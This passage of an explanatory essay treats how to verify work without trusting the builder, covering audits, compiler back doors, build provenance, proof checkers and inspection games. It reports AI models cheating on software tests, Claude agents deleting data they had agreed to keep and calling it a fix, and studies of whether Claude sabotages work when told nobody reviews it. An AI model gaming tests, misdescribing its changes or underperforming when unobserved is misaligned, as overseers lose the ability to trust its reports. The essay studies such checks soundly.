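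METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting every cheat as a failure penalises a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have done honestly, while counting cheats as successes credits it for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes data on some of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a long time horizon. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

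A checker who saw only passes and failures would have counted every cheat as a success and reached the largest figure. METR had more evidence, including the model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a task. But OpenAI provided that access, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR takes no payment for such evaluations, though it acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

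### Random sampling after the builder commits

Checking every item is often too expensive. Suppose an agent has sorted 10,000 invoices and put 5% of them in the wrong category. A customer checks 60, chosen at random. Each has a 95% chance of being right, so the chance that all 60 are right is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

and she finds at least one mistake about 95% of the time. If the builder chooses the 60, he can take them from the 9,500 correct invoices, and she finds nothing.

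Checking a random sample of invoices takes the customer as much work as checking a sample the builder chose, but it gives much stronger evidence. A random sample is about 22 times as likely to contain no errors if every invoice is right as it is if 5% are wrong. If the builder picked the sample to be free of errors, the customer will find none in either case.

The number of checks needed depends on the error rate the customer wants to rule out and hardly at all on the total number of invoices, so 60 checks would do just as well for ten million. As a rule of thumb, if *n* random checks find no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 checks. If the 10,000 invoices contained a single disastrous mistake, 60 checks would miss it 99.4% of the time. Random sampling therefore suits common errors that each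 do modest harm, but it is a bad way to look for one hidden back door in a program.

The builder must commit to the work before the customer draws the sample. If he learns which 60 invoices she will check, he can correct those and ignore the rest. He can commit by handing everything over, or by publishing a *cryptographic hash*, a short string computed from the files. If he later changed a file, the files would no longer match the published hash. In Freivalds's test, the checker likewise waits for the matrix before she tosses her coins.

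The customer also needs a random selection that nobody can manipulate. After the November 2026 election, ten employees of Pennsylvania's Department of State took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to produce a 20-digit number (*Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). The number determined which batches of ballots the counties had to recount by hand, so an official who wanted to protect a bad batch would have had to control the dice.

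### Software independence in voting

Election results are hard to check because a secret ballot leaves no list of who voted for whom. If a machine records a vote wrongly, nobody can go back to the voter and ask.

*On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems*, a 2006 paper by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed requiring voting systems to be *software-independent*. A system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome of an election. The software doesn't have to be correct, and voters don't have to trust the company that wrote it, but if a fault changes the winner, the system must leave evidence of the change.

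A touch-screen voting machine that stores only electronic totals is not software-independent, because a bug or an attacker can alter the totals and leave nothing to compare them with. A scanner that counts hand-marked paper ballots can be software-independent, because people can recount the ballots. Rivest and Wack call a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can also recover the right result without rerunning the election.

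Paper helps only if it records what the voter chose. Georgia's touch-screen machines print a ballot with a readable list of choices and a QR code, and the scanner counts the code. Voters can check the list but not the code. If faulty software printed a code that didn't match the list, a hand count of the lists would reveal it.

Georgia's audit of ballot images after the 2026 election found discrepancies in 204 images, out of 4.2 million ballots cast, and confirmed the outcome of all 1,155 contests, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). The audit is good evidence against an ordinary counting error but weaker evidence against an attack on the scanners, because an attacker who controlled them could alter the images as well as the totals.

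### Risk-limiting audits

Software independence makes a wrong result detectable, but someone still has to check for it. In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012), Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark explain how much checking is enough. Officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence doesn't become strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest possible chance that the audit lets a wrong outcome stand. With a limit of 10%, a wrong outcome leads to a full hand count at least 90% of the time, whether a bug, a mistake or an attack caused it.

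The 2026 Senate election in Texas shows how few ballots this can take. James Talarico beat Ken Paxton by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). That is a margin of about 12 points, or 56% to 44% if every ballot went to one of the two. In one simple method, officials would keep a running score:

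1. Start at 1.
2. For each sampled ballot for Talarico, multiply the score by 0.56 ÷ 0.50 = 1.12.
3. For each sampled ballot for Paxton, multiply it by 0.44 ÷ 0.50 = 0.88.
4. Stop when the score reaches 10.

The score is a likelihood ratio that compares the reported result with a tie. If the sample contained 185 ballots for Talarico and 145 for Paxton, the score would be about 11 and the audit would end.

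If the election were really a tie, each ballot would be equally likely to raise the score by 12% or lower it by 12%, so the score would behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching $10, because with a higher chance he could expect to make money by quitting at $10, and the game would not be fair. If Paxton had actually won, the score would be even less likely to reach 10, so stopping at 10 keeps the risk at or below 10%.

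If the reported result is right, this method needs about 330 ballots on average. Officials need fewer if the equipment records how it read each ballot, because they can compare each sampled paper ballot with its record. For a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's formula then gives a sample size of 4.8 divided by the margin, if the sample contains no errors. For a 12-point margin, that is 4.8 ÷ 0.12 = 40 ballots.

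The invoice calculation shows why a sample of 40 ballots can be enough. Moving one vote from Paxton to Talarico changes the margin by two votes, so the equipment would have had to misread at least 6% of the ballots to create a false lead of 12 points. If it had misread 6%, the chance that 40 random ballots would include none of the misread ones is 0.94⁴⁰, or about 8%.

| Margin | Average sample using paper alone | Sample using a record of each ballot (no errors) |
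|---|---|---|
| 12 points | About 330 | 40 |
| 1 point | About 46,000 | 480 |

Texas held its first statewide risk-limiting audit after the November 3 election, and 16 other states conduct similar audits, according to Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026). All 50 states run some kind of post-election audit, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, so most rely on other methods.

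Wyoming required its counties to hand-count 5% of the ballots for certain offices in 2026. A fixed share is easy to explain, but it doesn't adjust for the margin of victory, so officials count far more ballots than they need in a landslide and may count too few in a close local race. The Wyoming audit cost only about $500 in two counties and nearly $70 in another, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). All 23 counties confirmed the machine counts.

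Campbell County's auditors found ten discrepancies and attributed all of them to the people who counted by hand. Hand counts can be wrong, but paper ballots are still useful because officials can check them again when two counts disagree and find out which one is wrong.

A risk-limiting audit also takes the ballots as given. It can't show that the voters were eligible, or that nobody removed a box of ballots before the count. Officials need other records for that, such as voter lists and an account of who held the ballots at each stage.

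### Registered reports in science

Readers of scientific journals are often like the customer whose builder chose the 60 invoices. Researchers can decide which experiments to write up after seeing the results, and journals tend to prefer results that support a hypothesis. Someone who reads about ten successful experiments doesn't know how many unsuccessful ones were never published.

In a *registered report*, researchers submit their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis to a journal before they collect the data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan properly. The researchers can't quietly change the hypothesis to fit the data, and they have much less reason to hide a disappointing result.

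In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

It is hard to believe that 96% of studies really succeed, because experiments sometimes miss real effects. If a typical study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only 80% of studies would succeed even if every hypothesis in psychology were true. So either the researchers behind the ordinary articles are nearly always right and run exceptionally sensitive experiments, or some of the failures are missing or were turned into successes during the analysis.

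Selective publication and flexible analysis may not explain the whole gap. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, while ordinary articles contained hardly any, and researchers often choose to replicate findings they doubt. But the success rate was still only 50% among the 30 registered reports that tested something new, so replications can explain only a small part of the difference.

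Researchers may also save their riskier ideas for registered reports, because the format guarantees publication even if the idea fails. Scheel and colleagues couldn't rule this out, since nobody had randomly assigned researchers to a format. A registered plan also doesn't stop anyone from inventing data, so editors would still want to see the spreadsheet of individual patient data that Carlisle asked for.

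### How much of the evidence does the builder control?

The table lists common kinds of evidence, starting with those the builder controls most.

| Evidence | What the builder controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's own report | Everything in it | Any claim may be false |
| Examples the builder selects | Which items the checker sees | Defects in all the other items |
| Visible tests | How closely the work fits the tests | Work that passes these tests and little else |
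| A log that another system writes | The actions, but not the record of them | Important facts that the log doesn't cover |
| Held-out tests | The work, unless the builder can find or guess the tests | Failures that no test covers |
| A random sample drawn after the builder commits | The work | Rare defects |
| Records or repeat work by independent people | Nothing, unless they collude | Mistakes that those people share with the builder |

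The last row includes wages that an employer reports to the tax authority, and *reproducible builds*, in which several people separately turn the same source code into a program and check that the results are identical. Volkswagen's laboratory results belong with the visible tests, because the company knew the test schedule in advance.

The order does not always match the strength of the evidence. A builder's admission that the work is broken can be better evidence than a few held-out tests, even though he controls what it says. And a random sample is useless if the checker examines the wrong property. Combining methods helps most when they have different weaknesses. A customer could use held-out tests to look for a rare failure she can describe in advance, and random sampling to find common failures she did not expect.

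### Testing an accusation against Claude Code

An accuser can also choose evidence selectively or misread it, so a checker should ask whether the accuser could have produced the same evidence if the accusation were false.

In late November 2026, several developers accused Anthropic's Claude models of secretly damaging work on other AI systems. One of them, who posts as Astropulse, compared two image generators he had built, one with Claude and one with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The Claude version still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while the Neon version produced clean ones after 4,000 (Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts*, 2026). The comparison is weak evidence of sabotage. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on a single job ranged from 33 to 91, so one good result from Neon and one bad result from Claude could easily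 be luck.

The head of Keeper, a matchmaking company, asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the company's code, and Neon reported that Claude had. This report would be stronger evidence if Neon had also examined similar code that Claude had never touched and found nothing wrong.

Keeper then published a timeline based on work logs, messages and the code's history. According to Freedom Bunker, it shows that Claude agreed to keep members' preferences about skin tone, and that its agents later deleted them and described the change as a fix. If the records are genuine, they are good evidence that the change violated an instruction and that describing it as a fix was misleading. They are much weaker evidence of sabotage, because one of the agents had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait", which suggests it misapplied a rule. Keeper, which made the accusation, also chose which records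 to publish. Anthropic denies sabotage, but this is also a self-report.

In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), Xinya Du gave Claude Code the same jobs with different descriptions of their purpose. Some sessions contained only the job. Others added that the code would become training data for a new AI model, and some of those also included a statement that no human would review it. If Claude sabotages rival models when nobody is watching, its work should be worst in the sessions where it was told there would be no human review.

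*Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes tasks in which Claude's own account of its work did not affect its score. In the main task, Claude had to write faster code for a calculation on a graphics processor. The code counted as a success only if it compiled, gave the right answers on newly generated inputs and ran faster than the original.

The first results seemed to support the accusers. Claude succeeded 92% of the time with no added description and 69% when the description said it was writing unreviewed training data. In a larger rerun on 36 new calculations, the drop shrank to 7%, according to らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026). The 95% confidence interval ran from a 25% fall to an 11% rise, so the rerun is compatible with a substantial drop or none.

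The 20-minute time limit may explain part of the original gap, because Claude worked longer in the unreviewed sessions and the limit affected them more. A later version of the study covered 855 sessions and allowed 60 minutes for this job. Zafar reports that about nine in ten attempts then succeeded under every description. The unreviewed sessions still took 25% longer, perhaps because Claude was checking its work more carefully, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

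In the other job, Claude had to fix a bug Du had planted in a program for training a small language model. Claude succeeded in all 162 sessions. This is evidence against blatant sabotage, but the job may have been too easy to reveal subtler sabotage.

Both jobs were also short and had clear tests, unlike the long projects that prompted the accusations. Testing Astropulse's claim directly would require having Claude and Neon each build the same image generator several times, then having people grade the results without knowing which model built them.

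## What must still be trusted?

A customer who runs an agent's code on fresh inputs doesn't have to trust the agent's account of it. But she still has to trust that her test measures the right thing, that the testing program works, and that her computer is running the code she thinks it is. Verification moves trust from the builder to a trusted base like this one. Some trusted base always remains, but it can be much smaller and easier to inspect.

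A tool can change the work after somebody has reviewed it, a specification can be wrong, and a checker can have bugs. Even when the tool, specification and checker each work well on their own, the builder and the checker can make the same mistake.

### A compiler that restores its own back door

People can read source code, but the computer runs a *binary*, a very hard-to-read file that a compiler makes from the source. Anyone who reviews the source therefore relies on the compiler to translate it faithfully.

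In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) described a back door that no one could find by reading source code. It depends on the C compiler being written in C, so that each new version needs an older compiler to translate it.

He begins with a harmless consequence. In C, the symbol "\v" stands for a control character with the code 11. To add this symbol to a compiler, a programmer writes the number 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it once. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v", because the new compiler already translates that symbol to 11. The number then appears nowhere in the source, and every new compiler inherits it from the previous binary.

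A compiler can inherit a back door in the same way. Thompson first changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password of his own that worked for any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. So he made a second change that caused the compiler to insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He built this compiler, installed it and deleted both changes from the source. After that the source looked clean, but every compiler built from it still had the back door.

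David Wheeler reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time somebody recompiled it. The group noticed the growth, but Thompson isn't sure they ever worked out the cause.

Cruder attacks on programmers' tools have worked on a large scale. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to use a doctored copy of Apple's Xcode, which added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps, according to an estimate by the security firm FireEye.

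Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone could meet that standard, because they would have to write the compiler as well as the program. He also pointed out that an attacker could hide the same trick in the hardware.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's answer is *diverse double-compiling*, which builds on an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper he first presented in 2005, explains how an analyst can test a suspect compiler if she has its source and a second, unrelated compiler:

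1. She uses the second compiler to compile the suspect's source. This gives her an intermediate compiler. Its bytes differ from the suspect's, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source describes.
2. She uses the intermediate compiler to compile the same source again.
3. She compares the result with the suspect, byte by byte.

If the suspect is clean, it and the intermediate compiler are two translations of the same source code. They should produce the same output from the same input, so step 2 recreates the suspect exactly. If the suspect has Thompson's back door, the source doesn't contain it, and nothing should cause the second compiler to add it. Step 2 then produces a clean compiler, which differs from the suspect.

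In this basic form, the suspect compiler must give the same output every time and be able to rebuild itself from its own source. The analyst checks this first. The second compiler may be slow, or even malicious, as long as it doesn't interfere with this job. The analyst can choose it after the attacker has finished, or write one herself, so the attacker would have to corrupt every compiler she might use.

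In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions. He tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

A match shows only that the source accurately describes the binary, so somebody still has to read the source. The second compiler also has to be different enough from the first. Developers applied the method to GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building other software. They got identical results on three versions of Linux, but all three used GCC, so Wheeler thinks this added only limited confidence. They later tried another compiler too. Hardware is harder to check this way because comparing two chips is much more difficult than comparing two files.

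### Matching a program to its source

An attacker can also tamper with the computer that runs the compiler, without changing the compiler itself. In 2020 attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and added code to its updates. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) points out that reviewing the source code would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers didn't change that code.

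Reproducible builds offer some protection, because an attacker would have to corrupt every rebuilder's machine to keep the files identical. Builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as the time of day or the name of a folder, and developers have to remove these differences first. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image.

*bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced in May that Debian had begun blocking new packages from its next release if its rebuilding service could not reproduce them. Gevers allowed for exceptions in a follow-up message. More than 98% of builds were already reproducible on every type of processor, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*.

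Customers who don't rebuild the software themselves have to trust the people who do. Reproducible Builds' *Distributed verification II* records a working session where developers were still discussing who should count as a trusted rebuilder and how many must agree. They also noted that "if someone wants to lie, they can lie" in a signed statement about a build.

If rebuilders all use the same corrupted compiler, their results will still match. A match also doesn't show that the source they received was safe. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression package, the attacker put a malicious file in the archive that packagers build from and left it out of the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt the package from that archive could have got a matching program that was just as malicious.

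Hugenroth and colleagues propose *attestable builds*, which need no independent rebuilders. The build runs in a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot tamper with. A small observer program in this area records a hash of the source before the build starts, because scripts in the source could otherwise alter the record. When the build ends, the hardware signs a statement that links the source, the finished program and the software running in the sealed area. A customer can check the statement almost immediately, even if the company keeps its source code secret.

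Their prototype built the Linux kernel and five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. It added about 42 seconds at the start and 14% to the build time, or up to 68% with stronger isolation.

The customer now has to trust the hardware vendor, which is a risk because researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from Intel's SGX, an earlier technology of this kind. If a build is also reproducible, machines from three vendors can each run it and compare the results. The customer then needs only one of the three vendors to be trustworthy, without having to know which.

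### What a signed build record proves

Many projects publish a *provenance record* with each release, a signed statement of which service built the release and which source repository it used. SLSA's *Build*, part of an industry standard for these records, advises customers to check the signature, confirm that the record belongs to the file they downloaded, and compare the repository with the one they expect. Even at the standard's Level 3, the record is trustworthy only "assuming you trust the build platform".

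A valid record makes it less likely that an outsider swapped the file. But it is almost no evidence against an attacker who has taken over the project's own account, because that attacker can publish a malicious release with an equally valid record.

This happened several times in 2026 on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. In May an attacker got code into the release process of the TanStack project and published 84 malicious packages. Their records named the correct repository, according to SLSA (2026). In August someone took over the account behind keyv, a component with about 127 million weekly downloads. The malicious versions had valid records, and the worm in them spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*.

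The security firm CloudSEK investigated a similar attack in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes its conclusion: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The provenance record still helped after the attack, because it identifies the exact source change the attacker made.

A valid record can also name an attacker's repository. According to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), npm identified each package's repository only by name, so an attacker who registered a name that the maintainer had given up could publish new versions of the package with valid records. A customer who compared the record with the repository name she had on file might not notice, because the names would match. GitHub, which owns npm, says it has fixed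 the flaw. The researchers who found it don't know whether anyone exploited it.

### Proving the wrong statement

A reader who has matched a program to its source still needs to know whether the source is correct. A proof can help, but it establishes only the statement that somebody wrote down.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp gives a tiny example with Sundance, a new solver. A script assumes that *x* = 1, withdraws that assumption, and then assumes that *x* = 2. The solution is *x* = 2, but Sundance ignored the withdrawal, reported that no solution exists, and supplied a proof. Philipp's own checker accepts the proof because *x* can't be both 1 and 2. The proof is valid, but only for a problem that keeps both assumptions, which is not the problem in the script.

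A checker can prevent this by reading the original problem directly and confirming that the proof starts from the right assumptions. Similarly, Necula and Lee's kernel itself computed what a packet filter's proof had to show. This ties the proof to the specification, but the specification may still differ from what the customer wants.

Even published standards contain mistakes. Philipp found a misplaced parenthesis in a definition in SMT-LIB, a standard language for describing problems to solvers. Another definition, read literally, gives different results from the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs.

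One remedy is to test the specification on examples. For 615 small programs, Philipp's system computed the solutions his specification allowed and compared them with an established solver's answers. They matched every time. This kind of test can catch a slip in writing the specification, but it misses any misunderstanding that is also built into the solver.

Omissions from a specification are harder to find. One of Philipp's specifications requires a checker never to accept a bad proof but sets no general rule about accepting good ones. A saboteur could build a checker that rejects good proofs whenever he wants and still satisfies the specification.

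A careful reader can look for such gaps, especially if the specification is short. But nobody can prove that a specification captures what the customer wants, because the proof would need a second formal statement of her wishes, which somebody would also have to check.

### Bugs in the checker

Checkers are usually simpler than the programs they check, but they still have bugs. Philipp found three proof checkers that accepted "proofs" of false claims. One of them, drat-trim, treated numbers with a leading zero as base 8, as some programming languages do, so it read −010 as −8. It therefore accepted a proof that two compatible conditions, that variable 8 is true and that variable 10 is false, contradict each other.

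He also found five solvers that reported "no solution" for problems that have one. In one problem, z3 had to find a set of numbers, chosen from 0, 1, 2 and 3, that contains 0 and still has four members when combined with itself. The set of all four numbers is a solution, but z3 reported that none exists.

Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the maintainers of the solver clasp had fixed both of its defects, and z3's maintainers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. The report about the checker drat-trim had received no answer. Somebody had already reported one of drat-trim's defects and proposed a repair, so a known bug in a checker can remain unfixed for some time.

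Developers can prove that a checker is correct, but they need another tool to check that proof. Philipp verified some of his own checkers with Verus, which checks programs in the Rust language, and he knows of three bugs that let Verus accept a false statement. Eventually developers have to trust some tool without proof, ideally a small one that many people have examined, such as a proof kernel.

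### Frozen specifications and paired checkers

Philipp designed his system assuming that any AI agent in it may be wrong, or may behave like an adversary rewarded for passing the checks. He also assumes that solvers may give wrong answers and that certificates may be fake. He doesn't consider attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine.

A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the specifications, the proofs and the code, about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust in total. No human reviewed the proofs or the code.

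The human reviews each specification for its intent, and other agents search it for counterexamples. The system then freezes the specification. Agents whose work it governs can report that it is unworkable, but they cannot edit it. Freezing keeps an agent from making its own job easier, but it also preserves any mistake the reviewers missed.

For every kind of certificate except one, separate agents write two checkers, and different tools verify them. When both run, a false certificate passes only if both wrongly accept it. One checker comes from Isabelle, and the other is a faster Rust program that Verus verifies by sending thousands of queries to z3.

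Since Philipp doesn't trust z3, his agents modified it to supply a certificate with each answer. The system certified all 3,726 answers that Verus had relied on across 20 programs. Those programs included the three Rust checkers, which therefore helped to certify their own verification. A checker from Isabelle also accepted every certificate, so the result doesn't rest on the Rust checkers alone.

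One specification, which defines the meaning of the questions that Verus generates, failed four of its six independent reviews. In the fourth round, the reviewer constructed a false claim that the system reported as fully checked. The system's own validation program reported complete success in every round, whether or not the specification had these flaws, so its reports were no evidence that the specification was sound.

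Philipp also had defects planted to see which ones the system would stop. The proof checkers and the program that checks Verus's translations stopped all 44 defects aimed at them. The tools that hold agents to the rules accepted 14 of the 17 aimed at them. After repairs they stopped all 17, but the repairs targeted those defects, so this is weak evidence that the tools would stop new ones. The same agents had written these tools as ordinary code, without proofs, and had tested them less harshly.

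The table lists what a user of the system must still trust.

| Still trusted | How Philipp checks it |
|---|---|
| The specifications (2,546 lines) and their Rust counterparts (2,538 lines) | Review by a human and by agents, and tests on examples |
| Programs that read the input files | Proofs, second versions or planted faults, but no human review |
| Code that prints the verdict | The system freezes it, like a specification |
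| Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, and the part of Verus that translates Rust | Mostly unchecked, apart from indirect tests of Verus |
| Tools that hold agents to the rules | The 17 planted defects |

The first row comes to about 5,100 lines, about 4% of the length of what the agents wrote, and one person can read it. The compilers and Isabelle itself are much larger.

Philipp is the study's only author, and most of the evidence comes from his own software. Of the 20 programs, three were the checkers, nine came from a tutorial he had written, and an agent wrote the other eight. Certifying every answer in these programs therefore shows little about how well the system would work on other people's code. The rule-enforcing tools also run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Moving the tools out of the agents' reach would help,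 but Philipp leaves that for later work.

Other people can rerun his checkers on the certificates without trusting him or his agents. They can't verify his account of how the agents behaved by rerunning the process that produced the proofs, because that process is not repeatable.

### When the builder and the checker make the same mistake

Using two checkers helps much less if both fail on the same cases. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and comparing the outputs. If each of two versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

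John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They found that separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

This can happen without any contact between the teams, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 10% of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. But on a hard input, both fail 1% of the time, so the rate of joint failure is

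0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate that independence predicts.

The same arithmetic applies when one AI model reviews another's work. Suppose a reviewer passes all good work and misses 20% of faulty work. One clean review has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5. A second, independent reviewer would miss 20% of what the first one missed, or 4% of all faulty work, so two clean reviews would have a ratio of 25. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses three-quarters of what the first one missed, the two together miss 15% of all faulty work.

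| Clean reviews | Faulty work missed | Likelihood ratio | A 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 5 | 83% |
| Two, independent | 4% | 25 | 96% |
| Two, with mostly shared blind spots | 15% | 6.7 | 87% |

All the agents in Philipp's system used models from one family, and nearly all used the same model. He calls two reviews independent if the agents worked separately without seeing each other's output, and he acknowledges that this doesn't make their errors independent. Shared errors are less dangerous in proofs, because two different tools check them regardless of what the agents conclude, but specifications and reviews have no such protection.

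Philipp's results also suggest that review by the same family of models is useful. In one case, an agent's tests for an input-reading program caught only 3 of 18 deliberate faults. A separate review exposed the problem, and 101 new tests caught all 18. An agent that starts afresh and has to find a counterexample can notice things that the agent that wrote the code missed. But he can count only the flaws that at least one reviewer found, so the number that every reviewer missed is unknown.

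He suggests using a second family of models for one member of each pair. How much this helps depends on how different the two families are, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. A customer can measure how many defects both reviewers miss by planting 100 in the work and giving it to each of them. If each misses 20 and their errors are independent, they should miss about 4 in common. If they miss 15 in common, the second reviewer has found only 5 defects that the first one missed.

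Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the result is only a rough guide. Even two very different reviewers can both approve the wrong work if the customer gives them the same wrong specification.

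## How do incentives shape what builders report and checkers find?

A customer with a reliable checker still has to decide how often to use it. Each check takes time or money, and if she has found nothing wrong for years, she has a reason to stop. A builder who expects her to stop has a reason to cheat. Economists study this problem with a model called the *inspection game*.

### The inspection game

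Suppose a builder can do a job properly or cut a corner that the customer will notice only if she inspects. He gains 10 if he cheats and she doesn't inspect, but loses 90 if she catches him. An inspection costs her 2, and catching him saves her 40.

| | Builder is honest | Builder cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Customer inspects | Builder 0, customer −2 | Builder −90, customer −2 |
| Customer doesn't inspect | Builder 0, customer 0 | Builder +10, customer −40 |

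If the checker always inspects, the builder stays honest, so she would rather save the 2 she spends on inspecting. If she never inspects, he always cheats, so she would rather start inspecting. The only stable outcome is for her to inspect and him to cheat at random, at rates that give neither a reason to change.

If she inspects 10% of jobs, cheating earns him nothing on average:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

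If she inspected less often, he would always cheat, and if she inspected more often, he never would. If he cheats on 5% of jobs, skipping an inspection costs her 0.05 × 40 = 2 on average, the same as inspecting.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, concluded that in games like this one, a heavier penalty reduces inspections but not cheating. If the penalty rises from 90 to 190, the customer needs to inspect only 5% of jobs, because 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 190 = 0. The builder still cheats on 5% of jobs, because that rate depends on the customer's costs, which haven't changed. If the heavier penalty made him cheat less, she would cut inspections until cheating was worthwhile again. A larger reward for honest work would also reduce inspections but not cheating.

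A common mistake is to treat another person's behavior as a fixed probability when that person is responding to you. Tsebelis calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island. A driver makes this mistake by treating the chance of meeting the police like the chance of rain. Rain doesn't depend on who goes out, but the police respond to how many people speed.

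The evidence for his conclusion is indirect. He cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. Weak data could explain that finding as well as his theory does. The model also becomes hard to believe when the penalty is very large. With a penalty of 9,990, the customer would inspect one job in a thousand, and the builder would still cheat on one in twenty. Real customers rarely know how often builders cheat, so they can't adjust their inspections this precisely.

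To reduce cheating, Tsebelis advises changing the inspector's payoffs. If an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.2 instead of 2, the cheating rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. This is another reason to ask builders for certificates, which make checking easy.

### Committing to inspect

The customer can do much better by committing to an inspection rate in advance, as von Stengel (2014) shows in *Recursive Inspection Games*. Suppose she announces that after each delivery she will roll a ten-sided die in front of the builder and inspect if it shows a 1. Cheating then earns him nothing on average. If that isn't enough to keep him honest, she can announce a slightly higher rate, so that cheating loses him money on average. Her inspections cost 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per job, whereas without commitment she loses 2 per job on average, mostly to cheating she misses.

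The customer inspects at the same rate in both cases, but a committed customer keeps inspecting when she finds nothing wrong. Tsebelis thought that moving first would not help the police because they would cut back once people stopped breaking the law, but that is true only if they are free to cut back.

Commitment also makes a larger penalty useful. If the penalty rises to 190, the customer can switch to a twenty-sided die, which halves her costs and still leaves the builder no reason to cheat.

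The commitment to inspect is hard to keep because every inspection of an honest builder looks like a waste of money. A legal requirement can help, such as Wyoming's rule that counties hand-count 5% of certain ballots. A public dice roll like Pennsylvania's can also help, because people would notice if officials skipped it.

A fixed budget can weaken the commitment. Suppose the customer can afford one inspection for two deliveries, and the builder sees when she uses it. By von Stengel's formula, she should inspect the first delivery with a probability of 1 in 11 and otherwise inspect the second. The builder is honest on the first delivery, but if she inspects it, he knows she can't inspect the second and cheats on that one. She can avoid this by deciding at random, separately for each delivery, whether to inspect it, but then she can't know in advance how many inspections she will have to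 pay for.

The inspection rate she needs is the builder's gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty. If he gains 10 by cheating and can lose only 30, she has to inspect 10 ÷ 40 = 25% of jobs. If he has nothing to lose, she has to inspect them all. If she notices only half of the cheating in the jobs she inspects, she has to inspect twice as many.

Inspections don't deter honest mistakes, because a builder who believes his work is correct has no reason to change it. Inspections may also reduce the effort of builders who resent them, but the model leaves out this effect.

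### Which reports are worth checking?

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the economist Robert Townsend studied contracts in which one side sees the outcome and the other has to pay to verify it. He showed that it can be efficient to check only some reports, chosen by what they claim.

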